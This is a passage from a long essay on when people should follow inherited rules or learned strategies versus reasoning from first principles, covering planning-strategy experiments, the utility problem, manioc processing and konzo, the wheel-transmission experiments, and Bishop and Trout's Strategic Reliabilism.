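Feedback on moves alone did not help on the first three tests. On the road trip, people who received it scored 48.8, not significantly different from the tutored group's score. The benefit of tutoring therefore shrank as the new task looked less like the training. Callaway and colleagues expect the benefit to be even smaller in real life, where nothing suggests the two tasks are related.

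The explanation and the waiting seem to help only when combined. In a separate experiment, people who received both scored 87.5, against 75.8 for practice alone. Those who only saw which location they should have inspected scored 71.8, and those who only had to wait scored 77.7. Neither score differed significantly from practice alone.

A written guide can help if people have it in front of them. In *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies*, Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder (2021) turned computed strategies into flowcharts for three similar tasks in which a monkey climbs a tree. The table shows people's median scores per round, and a computer's average scores when it followed the flowchart exactly and when it used the best strategy.

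| Where rewards vary most | People without flowchart | People with flowchart | Flowchart followed exactly | Best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last step | 33.25 | 36.80 | 39.17 | 39.97 |
| First step | 22.85 | 24.45 | 28.47 | 30.14 |
| Equally at all steps | 4.00 | 6.20 | 7.03 | 9.33 |

The gain in the second task was not statistically significant. The third had the largest relative gain, but its flowchart was the hardest to use, and its sessions averaged 51 minutes, compared with 8 to 10 for the others. Because the flowcharts are simplifications, even following them exactly scores below the best strategy, by only 2% in the first task but about 25% in the third.

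The groups aren't perfectly comparable, because people with a flowchart earned a bonus for following it, while the others earned one for their score. Still, these experiments show that people can benefit from a good strategy without working it out themselves, at least in artificial tasks where every piece of information has a known price.

The strategy also has to fit the size of the problem. Consul, Heindrich and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning*, tested people on a flight-planning task with 10 final destinations and routes of 4 to 6 steps. People who saw demonstrations of choosing the best destination first and then planning how to get there averaged 204 points a round, about 15% more than the 177 averaged by people who only practised. Training on smaller versions of the problem, with strategies computed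 for those versions, produced no significant gain.

### When extra routines slow the search

Each learned routine also adds a choice at every step. In the 6-step problem, suppose a person learns 5 routines that each combine several steps, and these shorten the solution to 4 steps. They now have 15 choices at each step, and 15⁴ = 50,625 sequences to search instead of 1,000,000. If they learn 10 routines that shorten the solution only to 5 steps, they have 20⁵ = 3,200,000 sequences to search, which is more than with no routines.

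In general, k extra routines reduce the search if

(b + k)^m < b^n

where b is the original number of choices, n is the original number of steps and m is the number of steps with the routines. With 5 extra routines, shortening the solution from 6 steps to 5 is enough, because 15⁵ is 759,375. With 10, it has to fall to 4, where 20⁴ is 160,000.

The computer scientist Steven Minton studied this trade-off, now called the utility problem, in a 1980s problem-solving program called PRODIGY. The program learned rules from its own attempts at tasks such as stacking blocks and scheduling jobs. In *Acquiring effective search control rules* (1987), Minton, Carbonell and colleagues explain that the total benefit of using such knowledge has to exceed the total cost of checking whether it applies. For a single rule, this means

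value per decision = share of decisions where the rule applies × effort saved each time − effort of checking

Suppose a rule saves 100 units of effort when it applies, but it applies to only one decision in 50, and checking whether it applies takes 3 units every time. The rule saves an average of 2 units per decision and uses 3, so the program would be faster without it.

PRODIGY monitored its rules and discarded those that took more effort to check than they seemed to save. According to Zito-Wolf's (1991) review of Minton's book on the program, *Learning Search Control Knowledge*, it typically kept only about 20%. With these rules it solved problems two to three times as fast, close to the speed it reached with hand-written rules. Most of the useful rules came from failed choices or from goals that interfered with each other, although this may have been due to the kinds of problems Minton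 chose.

Discarding bad rules one at a time may not be enough. *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules* distinguishes single rules that are slow to check from large collections of rules that together slow a program down. A program with 1,000 rules that each take a hundredth of a second to check would need 10 seconds per decision if it checked them one by one.

Zito-Wolf points out that routines and PRODIGY's rules save effort in different ways. A routine reduces the number of steps, while a rule about which options to try reduces the number of choices at each step. The two can be combined. If the person with 10 extra routines can tell which 8 of their 20 options are worth considering at each step, the number of possible sequences falls from 3,200,000 to 8⁵ = 32,768.

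This may be why chess masters can know tens of thousands of patterns without slowing down. They recognise the relevant pattern without searching through the others, much as Klein's fire commanders recognised a type of fire. The utility problem probably applies more to methods that people have to compare deliberately. An office worker with 20 spreadsheet macros may spend longer finding the right one than the job would take by hand.

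### When the missing detail matters

An abstraction saves effort by leaving things out, so it can fail when one of those things matters. Consul and colleagues created such a case in a second experiment. Each of four possible destinations was worth at most 100 points, but every route to a given destination passed through one location with a 10% chance of a 1,500-point loss. Checking that location used 10 points, while the possible loss there averaged 150 points.

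The researchers taught one group to choose a destination, check the risky location on the way and switch to another destination if they found the loss. Another group learned a version in which they never reconsidered the destination. The first group averaged −27 points a round and the second −94, which was not significantly better than the −103 of people who saw no demonstration. A computer using the first group's strategy scored about 41 on the same problems, so people had not fully learned the strategy from watching it.

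An abstraction can also fail when the problems change. Inspecting the final locations first works when the last step has the largest rewards. In Skirzyński and colleagues' second task, rewards are as high as 48 at the first step but no higher than 4 at the last. Someone who kept inspecting final locations until they found a 4 would gain about 3.6 points from the final reward and lose about 3.3 to inspections, for a net gain of 0.3. Inspecting the first step instead, as in the flowchart designed for that task, earns an average of 28.5 points.

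People don't reliably notice such changes. In a follow-up experiment by Callaway and colleagues, people kept using the strategy they had been taught after moving to a setting where it was neither especially good nor especially bad. The researchers concluded that people had learned a way of planning but not when to use it. Someone who knows only to look at the end first has no reason to change when the rewards move. If they also know that this works because the largest differences are at the end, they can look for the largest differences in the new task and start there.

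## When is it worth reasoning from first principles?

First-principles reasoning means deriving an answer from basic facts and causes, without relying on precedent or inherited rules. Someone who knows why a strategy works can adapt it when conditions change, but finding out why takes time.

Suppose a cook roasts a 10-pound turkey for 200 minutes, following a rule of 20 minutes per pound. For a 20-pound turkey, the rule gives 400 minutes. The cook could instead start from how heat spreads. Heat takes four times as long to reach the middle of something twice as thick, so cooking time rises with the square of the thickness. If the birds have the same shape, weight rises with the cube of the thickness, so cooking time rises with weight to the power of 2/3. Doubling the weight multiplies the time by 2^(2/3), or about 1.59, which gives about 317 minutes.

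The cook still relied on the old rule for the 200 minutes and on physicists for the law about heat. In practice, people reason from first principles about the part of a problem where they doubt the precedent, and accept precedent for the rest.

Even this takes work that following a recipe doesn't. The cook has to find the relevant facts about heat, decide what to leave out of the model, such as stuffing, and assume that both birds go into the oven equally cold. They also have to check each step. If they wrongly assumed that cooking time is proportional to thickness instead of to its square, they would get 252 minutes, and the middle of the turkey might be raw.

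Even a good reasoner can fail without the relevant facts. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) discusses *The Secret of Our Success*, in which the anthropologist Joseph Henrich collects stories of European explorers who were stranded in unfamiliar places and usually starved to death with plenty of food around them.

### How errors accumulate

A long argument can easily be wrong even if each of its steps is probably right. If every step has to be right and errors at different steps are independent, then

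chance that all the steps are right = pⁿ

where p is the chance that a single step is right and n is the number of steps. Ten steps that are each 95% reliable are all correct with a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

| Number of steps | Each step 90% reliable | Each step 95% reliable | Each step 99% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 35% | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 12% | 36% | 82% |

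To be 95% sure of a ten-step argument, a person needs steps that are each about 99.5% reliable.

Real arguments can be more reliable than this. If all ten steps depend on one measurement and nothing else can go wrong, a 5% chance of a bad measurement leaves a 95% chance that the conclusion is right. Small errors in a numerical estimate also tend to partly cancel. If ten numbers are each off by about 10% in a random direction, their product is typically off by about 32%. But if all ten are 10% too high, the product is 2.6 times the true value.

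Checking each step makes a large difference. Suppose an argument has ten steps, each with a 5% chance of error. If the reasoner catches and corrects 80% of errors as they occur, the chance of an error at each step falls to 1%, and the chance that all ten steps are right rises from 60% to 90%.

Testing early also saves time. Suppose each step takes an hour, and a test always shows whether the work so far is right. Someone who tests only at the end, and starts again after a failure, needs 1.67 attempts on average, or 16.7 hours of reasoning. Someone who tests after every step repeats only the step that failed, and needs 10.5 hours. Despite the extra tests, testing after every step is faster overall as long as each test takes less than about 42 minutes.

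Testing the conclusion can still make up for a weak argument. If a test catches 90% of wrong answers and passes every right one, a conclusion that was 60% likely to be right is 94% likely to be right after passing. The cook has an even better test, because a meat thermometer shows whether the turkey is done even if the calculation was doubtful.

### Solving a maze once or many times

A causal model is an account of a system's internal parts and how they produce its behaviour. The work of building one can pay off on later problems, and the writer John Wentworth, in *Gears-Level Models are Capital Investments*, uses a maze to explain how. ("Gears-level" is his term for a causal model.)

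People usually solve a maze by trying a path and turning back at dead ends. This black-box method finds what works without a model of why it works. They could instead look for a long chain of walls with only one gap. Any route between points on opposite sides of the chain has to go through the gap, so they can aim for the gap first.

Finding the chain can take as long as solving the maze, so it is little use to someone who needs only one route. But the chain stays the same wherever the route starts and ends, so it can be reused. If finding it takes 20 minutes and using it saves 5 minutes per route, four routes make up for the time spent finding it.

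Wentworth gives the example of a company that refinances car loans and wants more customers. It could test hundreds of combinations of advertising text, images and web pages and keep whatever works best. Or it could study credit records to learn how people with car loans behave. The tests are cheaper and lead directly to better advertisements, but the company has to repeat them when it advertises somewhere new or its audience changes. Knowledge about borrowers is more likely to remain true. It may also suggest advertisements nobody had thought of testing, or show which expensive tests are worth running.

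The better choice therefore depends on how long the company can wait. Wentworth contrasts a start-up that has six months of money left, for which only quick results matter, with a thousand-year-old vampire, who would care only about knowledge that lasts.

### What happens when conditions change

In *Gears vs Behavior*, Wentworth gives an example of a black-box rule that stopped working. The economist William Phillips examined almost a century of data and found that unemployment was low when inflation was high. A government might have concluded that it could keep unemployment low by creating inflation. But in the 1970s both were high for several years.

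Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had used models of how individuals make decisions to predict that the relationship between inflation and unemployment would break down. Unexpected inflation can encourage employers to hire, because the prices they charge rise before wages do. Once workers expect prices to rise, they ask for higher wages in advance, and hiring is no longer cheaper. The old data couldn't show this, because they came mostly from a time when people didn't expect lasting inflation.

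This is good evidence that a causal model can predict what a statistical pattern can't. It is weaker evidence that causal models generally do better, because Wentworth chose a case in which the model turned out to be right, and a wrong causal model can fail even in familiar conditions.

Wentworth also goes too far in calling this kind of knowledge permanent, because a causal model keeps its value only while the parts it describes stay the same. Knowing the chain of walls helps with new starting points, but not if someone moves the walls. What the loan company learned about borrowers would still apply if it changed advertising channels, but perhaps not after a new bankruptcy law.

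### Are causal models a good investment?

In *When Gears Go Wrong*, the entrepreneur mr-hire argued that detailed causal models are usually a waste of effort outside a person's main field and the most important problems they are working on. For other subjects, mr-hire recommended learning only what kinds of problem a theory applies to and what kinds of answer it gives. Someone who recognises a game theory problem can then hire an expert or learn just the part they need. An audience member compared this to programmers using library functions without knowing how they work inside.

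According to mr-hire, learning a partial version of a model gives 80% of the benefit for 20% of the effort. If the full model saves B hours and takes C hours to learn, its net benefit is B − C hours, while the partial version's is 0.8B − 0.2C. The full model is better only if B is more than 4C, so a theory that takes 50 hours to learn would have to save more than 200 hours to be worth learning in full. But mr-hire had no data for these percentages and admitted to playing devil's advocate.

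Audience members raised two good objections. First, someone who already has a few central ideas can learn new subjects much faster, as a physicist might when moving into biology, which would lower C for each later subject. Second, a person who knows only a theory's inputs and outputs may not be able to tell whether it will help with a particular problem. When asked how to test the advice, mr-hire suggested studying how good problem-solvers work, but accepted that this would show only that a method is common and effective, not that it is best.

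In a comment on Wentworth's essay, a reader argued that rough, general-purpose models are also capital. Simple games from game theory, such as the prisoner's dilemma, don't explain any particular situation in detail, but they are useful in so many situations that learning a few is a good investment. The reader suggested having a few detailed causal models and many rough ones.

Wentworth replied that game theory has some internal structure, since it divides a situation into separate agents who respond to each other. He also distinguished a black-box method from its results. Learning to run advertising tests is an investment because the skill applies to any product, whereas the results of one test quickly lose their value. I think this concedes most of the reader's point, since a person who has learned a good general method can reuse it without building a causal model.

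### Manioc and the inherited recipe

Bitter varieties of manioc, a root crop also known as cassava, contain compounds that release cyanide. The University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* reproduces Henrich's account of how the Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon make them safe. Women scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate the liquid, fibre and starch. They boil the liquid to make a drink, and leave the fibre and starch for two more days before baking them. The work takes about a quarter of their day.

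Henrich imagines a mother who asks why preparing bitter manioc takes so much work and decides that the purpose is to remove the bitter taste. She finds that she can do this with much less work. Her family feels well at first, but years later they develop symptoms of chronic cyanide poisoning, including thyroid problems and paralysis of the legs. Boiling the manioc removes the taste and prevents immediate sickness, but it leaves enough cyanide to do harm over time.

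The mother mistakenly treats taste as a test for poison. Tasting the food takes seconds but doesn't reveal whether it will do harm over time. That harm appears too late for her to connect it with the food, so she won't learn of her mistake from experience. Henrich concludes that people in her position do better to trust the inherited method, even though nobody can explain it.

This mother is hypothetical, and real Tukanoans may have better reasons for what they do. Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, point out that the early, laborious steps obviously help, because they remove most of the bitterness and prevent immediate sickness. The final step is only waiting. They asked Darna Dufour, whose cyanide measurements Henrich relied on, whether the wait changes the food, and she replied that it gives the bread a sourdough taste and a texture that people prefer.

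A Tukanoan woman therefore doesn't need blind faith to keep waiting two days. Mercier and Morin accept that people might like the taste because they grew up with it, and suggest testing the bread on people from other cultures. But their explanation doesn't weaken the case for keeping the inherited method, since people who wait for the taste still remove cyanide they don't know about.

Tukanoans also choose the poisonous crop deliberately. *Why “Bitter” Cassava?* (Wilson and Dufour, 2002) reports that they grow mainly high-cyanide varieties even though safer ones are available, and tests whether higher yields could be part of the reason. Henrich notes that these varieties grow well in poor soil, partly because the cyanide keeps pests away.

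### What happened in Africa

Wentworth quotes a simplified version of the story, in which the Portuguese took manioc to Africa but skipped the elaborate processing, and people there became ill. *Introduction and diffusion of cassava in Africa* (Carter, Fresco and colleagues, 1997) reports that the Portuguese began introducing the crop at their coastal settlements before 1600, and that Africans then spread it inland. Nweke explains in *The Cassava Transformation in Africa* that farmers first adopted it as a reserve against famine.

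African communities also have methods for processing manioc. *Dietary cyanogen exposure and early child neurodevelopment* describes a district of the Democratic Republic of Congo where women soak the roots, ideally for three or four nights, then dry them in the sun and pound them into flour. They often shorten the process during droughts or when trade is heavy. The district has had repeated outbreaks of konzo, a sudden and irreversible paralysis of the legs. *Konzo* links it to badly processed bitter manioc combined with a low-protein diet, and gives a total of 6,788 reported cases in Africa up to 2009.

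In a comment on Mercier and Morin's essay, a reader quotes the physician Hans Rosling, who investigated an outbreak of paralysis in Mozambique in 1981. Everyone there knew that manioc roots needed three days of processing. But after a terrible harvest, the government was paying record prices for processed manioc. Poor farmers sold all they had and came home so hungry that they ate roots straight from the fields.

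These modern cases show that people can understand the danger of skipping a step and still skip it because they are hungry or need money. Although the cases don't show what the first African growers knew, they make manioc a weaker example of reasoning overriding tradition than the usual story implies.

Cassava processing is a better example of what a causal model can add. *Processing techniques to reduce toxicity and antinutrients of cassava* explains that crushing the roots breaks open their cells, which lets an enzyme reach the main cyanide compound and break it down. Someone who knows this and can measure cyanide can test a new recipe in days, instead of waiting years to see whether people fall ill. They can also find out when the old recipe is no longer enough, such as in a drought, when roots contain much more cyanide and the usual processing may leave a dangerous amount.

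Researchers have since taught villagers to wet the flour, which reduces the remaining cyanide. According to *Use of the wetting method on cassava flour in three konzo villages*, 30–40% of households adopted the method in two villages in Mozambique, and fewer did in a third. In parts of the Democratic Republic of Congo, where konzo occurs every year, 68–94% did. The researchers think the Mozambican villagers had little incentive to adopt it while rainfall was normal and there were few or no new cases.

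### The wheel experiment

Manioc processing developed too long ago for anyone to know what its inventors understood. Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi (2019) therefore studied a similar process in the laboratory. French students tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible by moving a weight along each of its four spokes. Each weight had 12 possible positions, which allowed 20,736 arrangements.

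Students worked in chains of five, with five attempts each. Everyone after the first saw the previous student's last two arrangements and their speeds. After their attempts, students predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs.

Two principles determine the wheel's speed. It speeds up more easily when its weights are close to the axle, and it gets a better start when its centre of mass is above and slightly ahead of the axle. The best wheel is a compromise between the two.

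| Average over 14 chains | First student | Fifth student | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of the last wheel (metres per hour) | 123.6 | 145.7 | about 154 |
| Right answers about pairs of wheels | 4.60 | 4.47 | 10 |

By the fifth student, the chains had closed more than two thirds of the gap between the first student's speed and the maximum, but understanding had not improved. Keeping good designs and changing them a little was enough to increase speed.

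In another 14 chains, students could also write down a theory for the next person. Their wheels improved at about the same rate. Of the 56 students who received a theory, only six got one that covered both principles, 32 got one that covered a single principle, and 18 got something irrelevant.

Students who inherited half of the explanation understood that half better, and the other half worse, than students who had received no theory. Those who had learned to keep the weights near the axle built mostly balanced wheels, so they rarely saw what an unbalanced one could do. Wentworth is right that a causal model can suggest new options, but an incomplete one can also lead people to miss them, much as chess players who saw a familiar solution missed the shorter checkmate.

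### Did the students really learn nothing?

In *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, François Osiurak and his colleagues doubted the test of understanding because students could answer "no difference" for each pair, although this was always wrong. Students who assumed that all three answers were equally common might have chosen it about a third of the time.

Suppose students forced to choose a wheel would get 6 out of 10 right at the start of a chain and 7.5 at the end. If they chose "no difference" a third of the time, these scores would fall to 4 and 5. The improvement would shrink from 1.5 to 1 and be harder to detect. Derex and his colleagues found a slight fall, though the uncertainty range of their estimate barely includes a rise of one correct answer over the chain. The objection could therefore explain why they missed a modest improvement, but probably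 not a large one.

*Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture* (Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues, 2021) repeated much of the experiment with two longer tests that left out the "no difference" option. This time, understanding rose along with speed. *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations* reported the same result in a later experiment, where students received only partial or degraded information from the person before them.

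Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) ran a third version of the wheel experiment with 90 people in Gothenburg, using the original ten pairs of wheels but without the "no difference" option (*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*). Scores rose only slightly from one participant to the next and had no clear relationship with speed, so removing the option doesn't settle the dispute.

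The researchers also scored each participant's written theory from 0 to 4. These scores rose by about 0.4 per person over the first four people in a chain, and people with better theories built faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues conclude that participants did learn how the wheel works, and that the original test missed this because it asked them to compare wheels, whereas they had practised building them. However, everyone after the first participant had read the previous person's theory, so someone could write a good theory by copying and improving that one, without understanding it well enough to use it on a new pair of wheels.

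The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Derex and Boyd, in *Technical reasoning alone does not take humans this far*, say they claimed only that a technology can improve without a matching improvement in understanding, not that reasoning plays no role. In Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, Morin adds that imperfect understanding isn't the same as none. The students avoided many bad arrangements from the start, which suggests they had some useful intuitions about wheels.

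None of these experiments shows that better understanding made the wheels faster. People may have understood more because they had built and seen good wheels. In Osiurak's experiment, people who worked with the wheel understood it better than a group that never used it, which fits this explanation. To test whether understanding helps, researchers could teach some people both principles beforehand and compare their wheels with those of people who had no lesson.

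The task also favours trial and error, because everyone worked on the same wheel and track and saw the result of each attempt immediately. Wentworth predicts that people would learn more about the causes if they had to find good settings quickly for many different wheels, but these experiments didn't test that.

### What bow makers know

A bow is harder to design than the wheel, and a poor one can mean less food. Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood studied bow makers among the Hadza, a people in northern Tanzania who still hunt and gather. ASU News' *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021) reports that Harris and Wood interviewed 64 skilled makers aged 15 to 77 in five camps. They asked how small changes would affect a bow, such as whether an arrow would fly faster if the bow were harder to draw or the string sat further from the wood. The researchers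 then compared the answers with experiments and engineering research.

Hadza bow makers understood some of the mechanical trade-offs in bow design but not others. Older men didn't know significantly more than younger ones, and there was no evidence that a few experts understood much more than everyone else. Some design choices seemed to follow custom rather than an attempt to improve performance. Yet the Hadza get most of their meat with these bows.

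This supports Derex's main conclusion outside the laboratory, although Boyd worked on both studies. It also supports part of Osiurak's view, because the makers knew how some features worked. Harris argues that researchers shouldn't treat causal understanding and inherited custom as competing explanations. The interviews can't show how earlier makers invented the bow's features, and a man may adjust a bow well by feel even if he can't answer questions about it.

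### When the effort is worthwhile

Nobody has the time or energy to work out everything they use on their own. Derex and Boyd give the example of someone in the Arctic, who needs a kayak but also warm clothes, harpoons and many other tools. First-principles reasoning is therefore most useful for a system that a person will deal with many times, in different forms, because they can reuse the model they build.

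A large enough change in circumstances can justify the effort even for a single use. For an 11-pound turkey, the old rule gives 220 minutes and the calculation gives 213, so the calculation is hardly worth the trouble. For a 20-pound turkey, they differ by 83 minutes. The cook should trust the rule less the further the turkey is from the sizes people usually roast.

A quick test makes a doubtful argument much safer to act on. If the cook has made a mistake, the thermometer will show it before anyone eats. The mother who changed her manioc recipe would discover her mistake years later, when her family was already ill. If she could measure cyanide, she could try the same idea at little risk. The test has to measure what matters, though, and taste did not measure cyanide.

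First-principles reasoning is also more attractive when there is no trustworthy precedent. *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* (2024) used a tournament between strategies for copying and improving behaviour. Where earlier improvements had made the available solutions very good, individuals struggled to match them, and copying was often worthwhile. The best strategies still involved improving on what had been copied, but only when the likely gain justified the effort.

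According to the University of Notre Dame's discussion of Henrich, practices that help a group survive can spread without being efficient or true, so an old practice isn't necessarily a good one. Practices can also work for reasons their users would reject. Naskapi hunters in Labrador chose where to hunt caribou by reading the cracks in a heated shoulder bone. Henrich suggests this may have helped by making their choices random, so caribou couldn't learn to avoid them. A hunter who reasoned that bones can't predict the future would be right, but might then return too often to the same places.

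When nobody has faced a similar problem, there is no established method whose hidden benefits could be lost. A ten-step argument that is 60% likely to be right is a poor reason to abandon a method that works 90% of the time. But if the only alternative is a random guess among four options, following the argument raises the chance of a right answer from 25% to 60%.

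## Is using a rough method good reasoning or only an excuse?

A person who follows a tested rule may ignore facts they know are relevant, and may not know why the rule works. Philosophers disagree about whether this can be good reasoning or is at best an excusable failure to reason well.

On one view, good reasoning means following the rules of logic, probability and expected utility. The philosopher Edward Stein called this the Standard Picture of rationality. A common argument for it is that breaking the rules can lead to a guaranteed loss. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance of rain and a 60% chance that it will stay dry. By their own estimates, it is fair to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. If they buy both, they spend $1.20 and get back $1 whatever the weather. On this view, such beliefs are irrational, even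 if the short cut that led to them may be understandable.

In *Inquiry under bounds (Part 2)*, on The Brains Blog, the philosopher David Thorstad objects that the Standard Picture makes the same demands on a toddler, an adult and a toad, although their minds are very different. He is among those who instead judge a method by its results and by the time and effort it takes. Proponents of ecological rationality add that these depend on the environment, so a method can be rational in one environment and irrational in another. In their view, it makes no sense to ask whether a method is rational in general.

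### The admissions committee

The philosopher Michael Bishop (2000), in *In Praise of Epistemic Irresponsibility*, imagines a university committee that has to predict which applicants will do well. Its members could read all the grades, test scores and letters of recommendation and argue for hours. Or they could add each applicant's high school percentile rank to their percentile rank on a test, and admit those with the highest totals. Most academics would consider the long discussion more responsible.

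Bishop thinks this judgment combines two ideas of epistemic responsibility, or responsibility in forming beliefs. One is that responsible people have good reasons for their beliefs and make them fit the evidence. The other is that responsible reasoning tends to be more reliable, meaning that it leads to the truth more often. Philosophers already knew that well-supported reasoning could be unreliable in far-fetched cases, such as when a demon deceives a careful thinker. Bishop argues that it can also be less reliable in everyday predictions, where simple formulas often do better than experts who consider everything.

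He also borrows an example in which three brothers guess which of two German cities is larger. The eldest has heard of all 50 cities in the quiz and is right 60% of the time. The youngest has heard of none and is right half the time. The middle brother has heard of 25. He is right 60% of the time when he recognises both cities and half the time when he recognises neither. When he recognises only one, he chooses it and is right 80% of the time. This happens in 625 of the 1,225 possible pairs, so he is right about 68% of the time overall. If he learned about the other 25 cities but ended up knowing only as much as his eldest brother, his score would fall to 60%, even though learning about them would seem the responsible thing to do.

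To show how the two ideas conflict, Bishop describes an argument between two committee members, Beavis and Stuart, who both know the research on formulas. The sum of the two ranks puts Smith 6 points ahead of Jones. Stuart points out that Jones took harder courses at a more selective school and has better letters. He accepts that the formula is more reliable in the long run, but thinks the committee should use its judgment in this case. Beavis replies that people who overrule the formula are usually wrong.

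Stuart is more responsible if being responsible means fitting the evidence, because he considers facts that Beavis leaves out, but Beavis is more responsible if it means using the more reliable method. Bishop sides with Beavis. He thinks people value responsibility mainly because it helps them find the truth, so it would be perverse to work harder and be wrong more often.

Bishop overstates the evidence when he writes that no method of social prediction is more reliable than equal weights, however much time and computing power a person has. In Goldberg's study of 861 patients, which Bishop cites, regression did considerably better than equal weights. But his argument requires only that the formula do better than the committee.

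A defender of fitting beliefs to the evidence can also reply that the formula's record is itself evidence. If Stuart knows that overruling the formula usually leads to mistakes, he should take this into account along with Jones's letters. Bishop rejects this reply because Stuart can always point to relevant facts that Beavis has ignored. However, Stuart may not be able to weigh those facts well, even though they are relevant. If he can't, Beavis's prediction fits the total evidence better, and nobody has to choose between the two ideas of responsibility.

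### When to overrule a formula

Bishop and the philosopher J. D. Trout gave a rule for such cases in their book *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment* (2005). According to Alan Goldman's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, people should strongly resist overruling a formula that has proved more reliable than human judgment. They may overrule it if they have a theory that explains both why it usually works and why it will fail this time, or if nobody has tested it on the kind of case they face.

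Suppose test scores predict university grades because they measure how well applicants solve problems. If an applicant fainted halfway through the test, their score is misleading because it doesn't measure how well they solve problems. If researchers have tested the formula only on school-leavers, the committee has less reason to trust it for a 45-year-old.

Stuart could say he has a theory too, which is that class rank means less at a school with stronger pupils. But many applicants come from selective schools, so the formula's record probably includes people like Jones. To justify an exception, Stuart would need to show that the formula does badly with those applicants.

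Goldman objects that Bishop and Trout usually consider only two policies: never overruling the formula, and overruling it whenever one expects to do better. A person could also overrule it only when they feel especially sure. Suppose the formula picks the better of two applicants 70 times out of 100 and a committee member does so 60 times. If they disagree on 30 pairs, the formula must be right on 20 of those and the member on 10. Overruling the formula on all 30 would lower accuracy from 70% to 60%. But if the member overruled it only on the five pairs they felt surest about, and was right on four, accuracy would rise to 73%.

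The evidence on whether people can pick out those five pairs is discouraging. Bishop describes a 1968 experiment in which Goldberg trained people to diagnose patients from personality tests. One group received a simple formula, which improved their accuracy at first, but the gain gradually disappeared. Another group saw the formula's result for each patient and learned that it was about 70% accurate, and more accurate for extreme scores. Their own accuracy ended up slightly below 70%, so they would have done better to copy the formula's answers.

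People may not notice that they are making things worse. When Dawes introduced a formula at a hospital, clinicians told him about patients it had misclassified, but not about those it had classified correctly when they had not.

Goldman also doubts the evidence for one of Bishop and Trout's favourite recommendations, to stop using interviews to choose staff and students. He found that one of the four studies they cite had mixed results and two concerned only success in medical school, and he couldn't trace the fourth. Interviews might still help a department choose good teachers. By Bishop and Trout's own rule, results from medical students give that department little reason to ignore what it learns in an interview.

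### Strategic Reliabilism

In *Strategic Reliabilism*, Bishop and Trout (2008) define excellent reasoning as efficient reasoning that leads in a "robustly reliable" way to true beliefs about significant matters.

A method's reliability is the share of its judgments that are true on the problems its user can expect to face. A robust method applies to many problems and is reliable on every recognisable kind. Eyesight, for example, is a good guide to colour but is less reliable under artificial light. A person who stopped trusting it there would have a more reliable method, but could use it less widely and would have to check the light every time. Each exception makes a method harder to use, so at some point it is better to accept a few more errors than to add another exception.

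Bishop and Trout measure how demanding a way of reasoning is by the time it takes, including the time needed to start using a new method. That set-up time is one reason to add two ranks instead of fitting a regression, which requires data on past students and probably a statistician. A small college might reasonably prefer the sum even if regression were slightly more accurate.

Bishop and Trout measure the benefit of reasoning by the number of true beliefs it produces about things that matter. They imagine someone so absorbed in the distance between their shoelaces that they fall down stairs and forget to eat. Even if all this person's beliefs about shoelaces are true, Bishop and Trout rate their reasoning below that of someone equally reliable about how to prevent a war.

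The theory also supports specific advice. Suppose an editor asks a philosopher to write an article within six months. The philosopher might imagine each stage of the work and add up the times, but people who plan this way usually underestimate how long a project will take. Bishop and Trout recommend starting from how long similar articles took in the past, and adjusting only if this one is unusual. This requires less thought and gives a better estimate.

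### Is reliability enough?

Bishop and Trout assume, as a factual claim, that better reasoning tends to produce better results. In a review of their book, the philosopher Stephen Stich (2006) asks how anyone could test this. A test requires some way to recognise good reasoning apart from its results, and Bishop and Trout don't trust philosophers' intuitions to identify it. They could instead count how often each method is right, then check whether people who use the more reliable methods fare better. But this assumes that reliability is what makes reasoning good, which a defender of the Standard Picture would dispute.

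Stich also points out that false beliefs can be useful. He cites research in which unrealistically optimistic patients with HIV coped better and had slower disease progression. If good reasoning is whatever leads to good results, these patients should reason unreliably about their illness.

Bishop and Trout reply that accuracy and well-being usually go together but don't have to. A patient's practical reason to be optimistic may outweigh the reason to be accurate, but the optimism is still poor reasoning. They add that general advice about useful beliefs would be hard to give because people want such different things, while advice about accurate beliefs applies to almost everyone. This answers Stich's example, but it also means knowing how to reason well doesn't settle what the patient should do.

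Other critics object to including significance. Goldman gives the example of David Hume's essay on the immortality of the soul, which is brilliantly argued even if its conclusion makes readers unhappy. Bishop and Trout answer that significance only determines which problems deserve attention and doesn't depend on whether the answer is pleasant. The philosopher Ram Neta would judge reasoning by reliability alone, without considering significance or the time and effort required. Bishop and Trout reply that this would lead to advice nobody has the time to follow. That is a good reason to consider time and effort, but it doesn't show that the person with the shoelaces answers their question badly, since their mistake is spending all day on it.

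Buckareff (2008) argues in *Strategic Reliabilism and the Replacement Thesis in Epistemology* that the theory is incomplete and can't replace standard epistemology, because it can't address many of the questions that draw people to the subject. Bishop and Trout themselves say it isn't a theory of knowledge or justified belief, so someone who wants to know whether Beavis's prediction counts as knowledge needs another theory. This is a strong objection to abandoning the older questions, but not to the advice about admissions.

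### Reliable in which environment?

In *Reliabilist Epistemology Meets Bounded Rationality*, Giovanni Dusi tries to combine ecological rationality with reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Alvin Goldman, who introduced reliabilism, cited ignoring relevant evidence as an example of an unreliable process. But take-the-best ignores evidence and still does well in environments where each cue outweighs all the later ones combined. Dusi therefore proposes judging a process separately in each environment.

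He also requires normal conditions, to rule out strange luck. Suppose someone reads the temperature from a broken thermometer while a hidden helper keeps adjusting the room to match it. Their beliefs about the temperature are all true, but reading a broken thermometer isn't a good method, because it would fail without the helper.

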